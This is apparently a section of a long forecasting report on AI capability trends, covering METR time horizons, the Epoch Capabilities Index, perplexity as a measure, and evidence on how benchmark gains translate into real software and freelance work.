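WeirdML supports fast growth since 2023, but not the acceleration after 2024 that appears in METR's data. *WeirdML Time Horizons* shows the horizon rising from 24 minutes for GPT-4 (June 2023) to 6.2 hours for o1-preview (September 2024), a doubling every 3.8 months. It then rose to 37.7 hours for Opus 4.6, a doubling every 6.5 months. The early horizons are very uncertain (GPT-4's could be anywhere from four to 51 minutes), so the slowdown may not be real.

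### Why growth may have sped up

The most common explanation is a change in how companies train models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first major model trained to reason in writing before it answers. Companies train such models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This training works best when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and most of METR's tasks can be checked this way.

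If this explanation is right, the faster pace may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of spending on computing power. If a company raises reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% of its training, it can do fifty times as much without buying more chips. After that, the share can at most double, and further growth has to come from more total computing power.

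Another explanation is that AI now speeds up AI research. If so, the fast pace should continue or increase, because better models would speed up the research further. This can't account for much of the change in 2024, when models had horizons of minutes, but it could explain why the pace has stayed high since.

METR's November estimate doesn't show which of the two causes is at work. Its doubling time of 3.6 months shows no slowdown, but the top of its interval, 4.9 months, would be slightly slower than the January estimate. Both causes could also be at work at once, with help from AI making up for diminishing gains from reinforcement learning.

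### Extrapolating to 200 hours

Going from 44 hours to 200 takes log₂(200/44), or about 2.2 doublings. With the starting level fixed at 44 hours in late November 2026, the date depends only on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Months needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 months | 4.6 | April 2027 |
| 3.6 months | 7.9 | July 2027 |
| 4.9 months | 10.7 | October 2027 |

A range of six months is too narrow for a forecast of this kind, even if growth stays exponential. A fitted line pivots around the middle of its data, so if the true line is steeper than METR's, it is probably also higher today, and both differences would bring the date forward. The opposite is probably true of a shallower line, which would delay the date for both reasons.

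Errors in the human times make the starting level even more uncertain. If ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 also applies to the new tasks, the true level in November could be from 19 to 101 hours. Combining the high level with the fast rate gives January 2027, and the low level with the slow rate gives April 2028. Each extreme requires two errors in the same direction, so both are unlikely, but the range of possible dates is much wider than April to October.

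The dates also apply only if a 50% success rate is enough. The April 2026 model with the 17.4-hour horizon had a horizon of only 3.1 hours at 80% success, a gap of about 2.5 doublings. If that gap stays the same, AI would do 200-hour tasks with 80% reliability about nine months after reaching 50%, in spring 2028 on the central estimate.

None of this allows for a possible change in the growth rate after November, which is the subject of the argument over the shape of the curve.

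### The case for a plateau

"Exponential" here describes growth in task length, measured in hours of human work. It doesn't imply that AI ability is growing exponentially, or that ability can be measured on a scale where that would make sense. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no such scale exists, because no existing measure ensures that one more unit always means the same amount of improvement. Forecasters can still ask whether task length will keep doubling at a steady rate.

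In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that a plateau fits METR's data as well as an exponential does. They fitted METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that eventually levels off. The curve's inflection point, where growth in hours per month is fastest, was June 6, 2025, about eight months before the paper came out.

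They also proposed a reason for the shape. Their second model treats the horizon as the product of two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

- base is the ability a model has without special training in reasoning.
- reasoning is what that training adds, and is zero for models without it.
- γ₁ and γ₂ are constants that the data determine.

Base ability and reasoning each follow a separate sigmoid over time. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning.

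The multiplication explains how a series of plateaus can look like an exponential. Suppose several technologies take off one after another. While all of them are growing, the logarithm of their product rises steeply. The slope drops each time one levels off, and reaches zero after the last one does. Growth continues only if people keep inventing new technologies. Ge and colleagues therefore ask whether there will be another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and leave that question to experts in the field.

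Their model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, so later models can test it. The simpler sigmoid failed almost immediately. A sigmoid reaches half its maximum at its inflection point, and near that point METR had measured horizons of 94 minutes for o3 (April 2025) and 109 minutes for Grok 4 (July 2025). The ceiling must therefore be around 200 minutes, or a little over three hours. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon, and the lower end of its interval was 5.3 hours. METR had changed its tasks by then, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but raising the ceiling by the same percentage only brings it to about five hours.

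The two-part model allows more growth. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 173 minutes, and doubling that every seven months gives about six hours in July 2026. Reasoning would be near half its maximum at that point, so the model allows roughly one more doubling, to about 12 hours. But a model released in April had already reached 17.4 hours. In June, METR judged Mythos 5 to be roughly on trend, and in September it found Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks.

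These results refute the fitted dates and ceilings, but a later plateau is still possible. A sigmoid is almost identical to an exponential well before its inflection point, so we can't estimate the ceiling from the data until growth starts to slow. Ge and colleagues say that continued exponential growth is also plausible, and that they wanted to show how fragile the forecasts are.

METR's original paper considered a sigmoid and put its inflection point far in the future. The two groups got very different results from similar data largely because they measured errors differently. Ge and colleagues minimized squared errors in minutes, so the few models with the longest horizons almost completely determined their simple curve. An error of 20% is 36 minutes on a three-hour horizon but only 0.4 seconds on GPT-2's two-second horizon. METR fits the logarithms of the horizons, which gives equal weight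 to equal percentage errors. That suits the data better, because the uncertainty in a horizon is roughly proportional to its length.

On their own measure, the typical error was about 5 minutes for the simple sigmoid and 18 for METR's exponential. This difference doesn't clearly favor the sigmoid, because both errors are far smaller than the uncertainty in the measured horizons. METR's interval for GPT-5, for example, ran from 68 to 281 minutes.

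METR favors an exponential because, with only two parameters, it explains 98% of the variation in the logarithms of the horizons, which range from seconds to hours. METR also tried linear and hyperbolic curves, which fitted substantially worse. Horizons have kept doubling since then, as expected under exponential growth, but considerably faster than in METR's original exponential fit.

### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

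A doubling time that keeps shrinking means growth is faster than exponential. METR's data have looked like this since 2024, even on the old tasks. But a single change of pace would produce the same pattern, so the case for faster-than-exponential growth depends on whether there is a reason to expect more changes.

The main reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth is that AI may speed up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times for the speed-up, compared with a somewhat longer earlier period. METR thinks AI's own contribution probably explains most of the speed-up. If better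 models speed up research and faster research produces better models, each doubling should take less time than the last.

Cotra also says that faster research makes further improvements harder, because it uses up the easier ideas sooner. The number of human researchers still grows at about the old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep increasing just to maintain the new pace. She nevertheless expects the speed-up to grow. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

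The public time horizons give this view only limited support. If horizons tracked the capability measure METR used at Anthropic, doubling the pace would have cut the doubling time from 4.3 months to about 2.1, which is the bottom of METR's November interval. The central estimate of 3.6 months suggests a smaller change, although a trend that includes earlier models or other companies would understate any recent speed-up at Anthropic.

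People, like AI, fail more often on longer tasks, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing AI with the human success rate at each length instead of with a fixed 50%. On this measure, an AI that matched people at every length would have an unlimited horizon. Exponential growth always stays finite, so AI could reach that point only if its horizon grew faster than exponentially at some stage. The post estimated that AI would reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026–2027, with substantial uncertainty. METR gives the human success rates little weight because the people it hired had poor incentives to finish the long tasks.

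Faster-than-exponential forecasts have missed too. AI 2027 included such a curve for the 80% horizon. When tdo (2025) posted GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes in *tdko's Shortform*, another forum member replied that the curve showed four hours by the end of 2025. The April 2026 model was still below that, at 3.1 hours. As with the sigmoid, a different version of the curve could fit the later data.

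The choice between these shapes matters much less for 2027 than for later years. Suppose the horizon is 44 hours now and the next doubling takes 3.6 months. The table shows how long it would take to reach 200 hours and a working year of 2,000 hours if later doublings get steadily quicker or slower:

| Each doubling takes | Months to 200 hours | Months to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 7.4 | 15.8 |
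| The same time | 7.9 | 19.8 |
| 10% more time than the last | 8.3 | 24.8 |

The three dates for a 200-hour horizon are within a month of each other. For 2,000 hours they are nine months apart, and the gap keeps widening for longer horizons. If every doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months, in late 2029. If the doubling time stays constant, the horizon at that point would be about 45,000 hours, or 22 working years.

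## What is gained by combining many benchmarks into one index?

METR's time horizons come from one set of tasks, and the best models now pass most of them. An index instead combines many benchmarks. Easy benchmarks show how older models compare, hard ones show how newer models compare, and results from models tested on both allow the two groups to be placed on one scale. The best-known index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which scores GPT-4 at 126, GPT-5 at 150 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 174.

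### The problem with single benchmarks

A benchmark separates two models only if one of them passes tasks that the other fails. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, gives two examples of pairs that a benchmark would not separate. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get almost everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Epoch AI estimates that a typical benchmark is useful for one to three years, which is too short to measure a long trend.

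Gaps in the data add to the problem, because nobody runs every model on every test. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 needed to cover every model on every benchmark.

### How the statistical model works

The paper gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and connects them with a logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

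- C is the model's ability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose ability equals D should score 50%.
- α is the benchmark's slope. It is high if the tasks are all about equally hard, so that a small gain in ability raises the score a lot.

METR fits the same kind of curve to its tasks but measures difficulty by how long a task takes people, while the combined index estimates difficulty from the scores alone. The index also doesn't use release dates or computing power, so any steady rise in ability over time is a finding rather than an assumption built into the method.

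A small example shows how the method fills gaps. Three imaginary models have these scores:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 5% |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |
| Model C | not tested | 88% |

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so we can set the easy benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, as Ho and colleagues did with WinoGrande. For a score p, reversing the formula gives ln(p/(1−p)) = α(C − D).

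1. On the easy benchmark, 73% gives about 1 and 88% gives about 2. These are the abilities of A and B.
2. On the hard benchmark, A's 5% gives about −3 and B's 27% gives about −1. One unit of ability made a difference of 2, so the slope is 2. B's result then requires 2(2 − D) = −1, which makes the difficulty 2.5.
3. Model C's 88% on the hard benchmark gives 2, so 2(C − 2.5) = 2 and its ability is 3.5.

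Model C is therefore 1.5 units ahead of B. The formula predicts that C would score 97% on the easy benchmark, only nine percentage points more than B, so this benchmark would have hidden most of the difference.

Real scores never fit this neatly, so a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the total squared error. Ho and colleagues left out models with three or fewer scores, because one odd result could move such a model's estimated ability almost anywhere on the scale.

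### The paper's findings and forecasts

The best models gained 0.55 units of ability a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. That is about 13 points a year on Epoch AI's current scale.

To test how well such a trend predicts, Ho and colleagues fitted a line to the data up to the start of September 2024 and compared it with the following year's data. The line was slightly too low. The test was especially hard because OpenAI released its first reasoning models that month, and reasoning models set every later record in the data. The small error is somewhat reassuring for forecasters, though the test covers only one year.

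Since the paper came out, a second test of its forecast has become possible. Its trend, extended to November 2026, gives an ECI of about 167, and even the fastest growth in its interval gives only about 170. Fable 5.2 scored 174, so the forecast was again too low, and by more than in the first test.

The paper also looked for changes of pace and found that growth nearly doubled in the spring of 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. In simulations, the method usually detected a doubling of pace within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. A sudden steepening of the index therefore proves little alone, but it is a reason to look for other evidence.

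Google DeepMind paid for the research, and two of the five main authors work there. Epoch AI's *Overview* states that the ECI itself is an independent product and that Epoch AI has full rights to it.

### The index in late 2026

By mid-2026 the ECI combined 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a newer, Bayesian version of the calculation, which produces a range of plausible abilities for each model. Epoch AI publishes their average with a 90% interval, and sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

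| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 121–130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 141–144 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 | 159–165 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 159–166 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 | not given |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | not given |

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) puts the newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2 at the top of the index.

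Epoch AI calculated in September that the top score had risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At 14 points a year, the five-point gain between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 would have taken 4.3 months, but it took 67 days, or 2.2 months.

That looks like a doubling of speed, but the gap is uncertain. If each score could be off by about three points, as with Fable 5, and the errors are independent, the gap could be from half a point to nine and a half points, or between two weeks and eight months of progress.

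Comparing Fable 5.2 with the whole trend is safer. Epoch AI's trend line reaches 168 in mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174. Fable 5.2 is six points above the line, or about five months ahead of it, and at the top of the interval. Epoch AI described the score as higher than the trend before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted.

Part of the lead may come from revisions. Epoch AI recalculates every score when it adds results, so a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. GPT-6 Astra's score, for example, rose from an initial 166 to 169. If the recalculation also raised other recent models' scores, it would have raised the trend line too, and Fable 5.2's lead would be smaller. A forecaster should take all the scores from the same version of the index and be wary of charts that compare a new model's score with an older trend line.

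### What the index shows about coding

The ECI includes coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified and WeirdML, but also tests of mathematics, science, common sense and image understanding, so a model can gain several points without getting better at programming.

Combining such different skills makes some sense because models that are good at one tend to be good at the others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same field and 0.68 for pairs in different fields. A general score is therefore a reasonable stand-in for coding ability when comparing models released years apart.

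For comparing the leading models of the same season, it can give the wrong answer. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, splits the index by field:

| | All benchmarks | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | not given | 167 |

In the scores from before Astra's revision, GPT-6 Astra is two points ahead overall but three points behind in software, so a forecaster who used the overall score would name the wrong model as the best at programming.

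The unevenness differs by company. On SWE-bench Verified, the paper's model predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which tests the use of images, the errors were reversed. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who found a second pattern in the scores after general ability, strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, and named it "Claudiness".

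Forecasters can't extrapolate the software score to predict when AI will automate coding. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the calculation scales every field to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. If coding had advanced twice as fast as everything else since 2024, the chart would not show it. The software score can show which company is ahead and whether one model made an unusual jump, but it is noisier than the general index because Epoch AI will calculate it from as few as two benchmarks.

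### Whether a point is always worth the same

Epoch AI calls the scale linear and says that "in theory" going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. This claim depends on the logistic curve, under which a rise from 50% to 73% counts as equal to a rise from 88% to 95% on every benchmark in the index. Nobody has established that these are equal gains in ability. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well and would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others.

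The order of the models would hardly change, so the index is good evidence that Fable 5.2 is stronger than GPT-5. It is weaker evidence for claims about pace, including the claim that progress went from 6 points a year to 14. The choice of tests could also have contributed to that change. Ho and colleagues think their benchmarks lean toward mathematics and reasoning, the skills that reasoning models improved most.

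Some outside evidence supports a speed-up. Epoch AI found that growth in METR's time horizon accelerated by 40% in October 2024, less than the 90% acceleration it found in the ECI in April of that year. However, WeirdML's time horizons show no acceleration after 2024. Growth seems to have sped up, but the size of the change is doubtful.

The index improves on single benchmarks in one important way, by estimating how wide a range of ability each benchmark covers. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same difficulty on Epoch AI's scale. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes a gain of about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. At 14 points a year, that would take two and a half years on WeirdML and 11 months on ARC-AGI. Someone watching only ARC-AGI would therefore think AI was improving far faster than someone watching only WeirdML would.

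### Which errors average out

Combining benchmarks tends to cancel errors that differ from one benchmark to the next. If a model gets a lucky score on one test or struggles with another's answer format, its other scores reduce the effect on the index.

Combining benchmarks does not cancel errors that push scores in the same direction on many of them. Companies can train their models to do well on popular tests, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. Companies can also publish only their better scores. Epoch AI counters this by running tests itself and by using independent leaderboards, which publish results regardless of how well a model does.

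Broken tasks are a particular problem at the top of the scale. If 10% of the tasks in the hard benchmark above are impossible, Model C's 88% is a near-perfect score on the rest. Redoing the calculation without the broken tasks raises C's estimated ability from 3.5 to about 4.3 and leaves A's and B's unchanged, so the broken tasks had hidden about a third of C's lead over B. Weak tests that accept wrong solutions would instead raise scores.

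Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. If so, it overrates the first models to score well, which are the record-setting models that forecasters care about most.

Epoch AI's index counts each benchmark as a single average score, so splitting a test into two similar halves would roughly double that test's influence without adding any information.

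### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis instead runs all widely available models through the same tests. This avoids most of the gaps in the data that the ECI has to handle, and anyone can see which tests produced a score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes the index as a composite of 10 tests. It also reports that when Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over on about 8% of the tasks, so the published score partly reflects Opus's performance.

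The drawback is that scores can become hard to compare when the tests change. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reported that Claude Opus 5 topped the index with 61 points in the summer of 2026. In September, Improvado, a marketing-data company, listed GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 as tied at 53. *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 led with 65 in November. A chart of those three scores would show AI getting worse and then recovering. But the ECI puts both September models above Opus 5, so the drop more likely came from Artificial Analysis changing its tests.

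Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) faced this problem in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, which studies how quickly AI models lose customers to newer ones. Because Artificial Analysis rescales its index whenever it revises the benchmarks, they went back to the individual test scores and fitted a model much like Epoch AI's. The Artificial Analysis index is useful for choosing between models on sale today, but forecasters need something like the ECI to measure a trend over years.

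### From an index score to a time horizon

To predict when AI will manage a month-long project, forecasters need ability measured in hours of work, and METR hasn't measured every model this way. Some forecasters, and critics such as Naam, therefore convert ECI scores into time horizons.

Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between ability and the logarithm of METR's time horizon for about 60% of the models that had both. When they tested the line on the rest, ability accounted for 85% of the variation (an R² of 0.85). Individual benchmarks mostly did worse, with a median R² of 0.62 among the 18 with enough data. SWE-bench Verified predicted time horizons worse than guessing the average, which is surprising for a coding benchmark because METR's tasks are mainly about software.

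Their formula gives the horizon in minutes as exp(3.69 × ability − 4.58). If ability rises by 0.55 units a year, horizons would double about every four months, although the paper's main text gives five. By Epoch AI's simpler rule, five points on the ECI corresponded to roughly one doubling when the index launched.

How long a horizon does this imply for Fable 5.2? The answer depends on which measured model we start from and how many points make a doubling. Five points matches METR's doubling time of about 4.3 months for models released since 2023. METR's newer figure of 3.6 months implies 4.2 points instead:

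| Starting model | ECI | METR's horizon | Fable 5.2 at 5 points per doubling | Fable 5.2 at 4.2 points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150 | 3.6 hours | 99 hours | 187 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150 | 4.9 hours | 137 hours | 258 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155 | 12 hours | 168 hours | 277 hours |

(METR had put Opus 4.5's horizon at 5.3 hours in January, before it corrected its curve fitting.) The estimates range from two and a half to seven working weeks. A three-point error in Fable 5.2's score would change any of them by another factor of 1.5 or more. The connection between ECI and horizon is loose even for models that METR has measured. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 have the same ECI, but Opus 4.5's horizon is more than a third longer.

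All six figures are well above 44 hours, the value of METR's trend line in late November. Fable 5.2's six-point lead over the ECI trend would explain a factor of about 2.3, which would raise 44 hours to 101, close to the lowest estimate in the table. The higher estimates need another explanation, such as METR's new tasks being harder for AI or the conversion being inaccurate outside the range where Ho and colleagues tested it. No model in their table had an ability above 2.65, and Fable 5.2 would be at about 3.7.

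Converting ECI scores to time horizons works best for small steps. GPT-5.5, which still had no time horizon in mid-2026, has an ECI of 159. Starting from Opus 4.6, either conversion rule gives it a horizon of 20 to 22 hours. Converted horizons shouldn't count as independent confirmation of METR's trend, because the conversion uses METR's data.

### Perplexity as an alternative

Forecasters could also look for a measure that needs no benchmarks. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, companies train a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. A model that predicts new text better has lower perplexity. The logarithm of perplexity is called the loss.

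Pachocki mainly wants to give AI companies a basis for shared safety limits, but a loss curve has advantages for forecasters too. It moves smoothly, doesn't saturate like a set of tasks, and needs no human graders. OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that this loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 by the time models began solving open mathematical problems.

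Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing the company's own curve and several objections. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argues that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, so a limit on loss alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so OpenAI's numbers and Anthropic's aren't comparable.

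In Kaplan's figures, GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. That version isn't directly comparable with the public index, on which the gap is 14 points, or a year of progress at the current rate.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much of models' general progress is not reflected in their loss. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the top open-weight score did, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether he measured perplexity on code or on web text. He isn't sure that this holds for the leading closed models. If it does, a forecaster who watched only perplexity would miss about half the progress.

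## Do higher scores mean more software work done?

Models with higher benchmark scores have done more real work, by almost every available measure. But they do less of it than would be expected from their scores, by a factor ranging from two to more than 100 depending on the measure.

### Would a project accept the code?

In March 2026, METR published a study of whether maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, would accept code that had passed SWE-bench's tests. Maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing solutions that recent agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, according to *Notas de investigación*, the Spanish version of METR's research notes. If that share holds for a model that scores 80%, maintainers would accept its code on only about 40% of the tasks.

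Agents could probably do better than this in practice. A human contributor whose code is almost right usually gets comments and tries again. METR limits its warning to agents working without such feedback or more careful prompting.

If maintainers always rejected half of the passing solutions, the trend in scores would not change. When the score doubled from 40% to 80%, the share of acceptable solutions would double too, from 20% to 40%. A time horizon is more sensitive to rejections. If maintainers rejected half of an agent's passing solutions at every task length, its success rate could never reach 50%, so it would have no 50% horizon.

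The rejection rate may be falling. Anthropic's score on FrontierCode, which grades code by maintainers' own criteria, rose by about half between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. So models are getting better at writing code that a project would want, as well as code that passes tests.

### Does AI make programmers faster?

In 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who did 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI use on each task. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterward they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

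That result is now out of date because it applies to models from early 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up from February 2026, which suggests that newer models do speed developers up. METR also concluded that this kind of trial had become unreliable, for two reasons.

Some developers refused to take part in METR's study, or kept certain tasks out of it, because they expected AI to speed up that work. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour jobs, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. If he keeps the five that AI speeds up out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI, METR will measure no speed-up. METR therefore thinks the true gain was probably larger than its raw data showed.

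The other reason is that many developers now run several agents at once. If a developer finishes three one-hour tasks in the same hour, each task still takes an hour, so a trial that times individual tasks will miss most of the benefit.

METR has since tried a design that avoids both problems. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts an existing model to a particular use.) People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

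This is some of the most direct evidence that a better-scoring model helps people do more. Fable 5 scores seven points higher than Opus 4.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which corresponds to a time horizon roughly three times as long, but the speed-up on this task was less than twofold.

The pilot covers only one task, whose result is easy to measure, so it resembles a benchmark more than most jobs do. It also compares two AI models with each other, so it can't show how much either one helps compared with no AI. And the number of hours saved depends on how fast the work was still improving. If people with Opus 4.6 made little progress after the fourth hour, a slightly faster script would "save" several hours.

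### Speed and value

People can work faster without producing much more of value. In a survey from May 2026, participants told METR (2026) that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times. METR asked about value because it expects answers about speed to be too high. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken far longer but isn't very important to the project. Answers about value can also be too high, since the developers in the 2025 trial were so wrong about their own speed.

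METR (2026) also worked out how the choice of tasks affects uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work. AI helps more with some tasks than others, so people shift their time toward the tasks it helps with. Suppose a researcher used to spend six hours a day planning experiments, which AI doesn't speed up, and two hours programming, which it makes four times as fast:

| What we compare | Time without AI | Time with AI | Uplift |
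|---|---|---|---|
| Her old day: 6 hours of planning, 2 of programming | 8 hours | 6.5 hours | 1.2 |
| Her new day: 4 hours of planning, 4 of programming with AI | 20 hours | 8 hours | 2.5 |

Both figures are correct, but METR gives reasons to expect the gain in the value of her work to lie between them. The figure for the old day understates that gain because it ignores the benefit of being able to switch tasks, and the figure for the new day overstates it because she would never have spent 16 hours on that programming without AI. A company that estimates how long its current AI-assisted work would have taken by hand will therefore tend to exaggerate its productivity gain.

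### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

Company records cover far more work than any trial. On November 18, 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often its coding agents finish tasks from its own researchers without human help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
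| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI explained its basic approach in *Research acceleration*, published on September 6, 2026. An AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those whose outcome was uncertain.

Leaving out uncertain cases can change the reported success rate a lot. If 30 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 35 clearly fail and 35 are uncertain, the published rate would be 30 out of 65, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. The November report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), has the same main title as the September report but used an updated method, so its figures don't continue the September series.

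Unaided success is also a strict standard. In the September data, researchers intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. An employer would still value many of those tasks, though they wouldn't count as automated.

The hardest problem is that researchers choose what to delegate. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If a team shifted its delegated work from 20% monitoring and 80% writing this kind of code to 40% and 60%, its overall success rate would rise from 36% to 47% without any change in the models.

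OpenAI saw the mix of tasks change between January and August, with large increases in technical help and monitoring, which may account for part of the rise in success. But researchers also began to delegate higher-level work, and if they gave agents harder tasks of the same estimated length, the figures would understate how much the models improved. OpenAI could separate the two effects by giving old and new models the same sample of past tasks.

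Use has grown even faster than the success rate. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in August and 5.7 by October. These figures show that researchers find the agents worth running, but not how much work the agents get done. Spending can rise because people switch to more expensive models, and agents can run for hours without producing anything useful. In interviews, researchers complained about "AI slop" and poor research judgment.

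OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep using the best agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60% of a team with agents would do as well as the whole team without them, agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. That is in the middle of METR's survey range, though both figures are opinions and nobody actually had to give up staff.

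The September report also describes a change in researchers' behavior, which is more convincing than self-reports. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts to a main help channel also fell, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel where the questions had moved.

### Freelance projects

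*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects that clients have already paid for, in fields such as architecture, animation, data analysis and web apps. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. An agent's score is the share of projects on which they judge its work at least as good.

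The table combines results from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* with those in Anthropic's November announcement:

| AI | Projects at least as good as the professional's |
|---|---|
| Best agent, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | About 21% each |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% |

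This is the best evidence that general benchmark scores track paid work. The models' order closely matches the ECI. In October, Epoch AI had Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place, and they are roughly tied here too. The final jump is too large to be explained by chance, since with 240 projects each score has a standard error of about three points.

The increase from 2.5% to 15.8% is partly due to better scaffolds, because the Center for AI Safety gave its three newer models a stronger scaffold than the earlier ones had. Anthropic published the results in the last two rows itself, and its tests may have differed in other ways.

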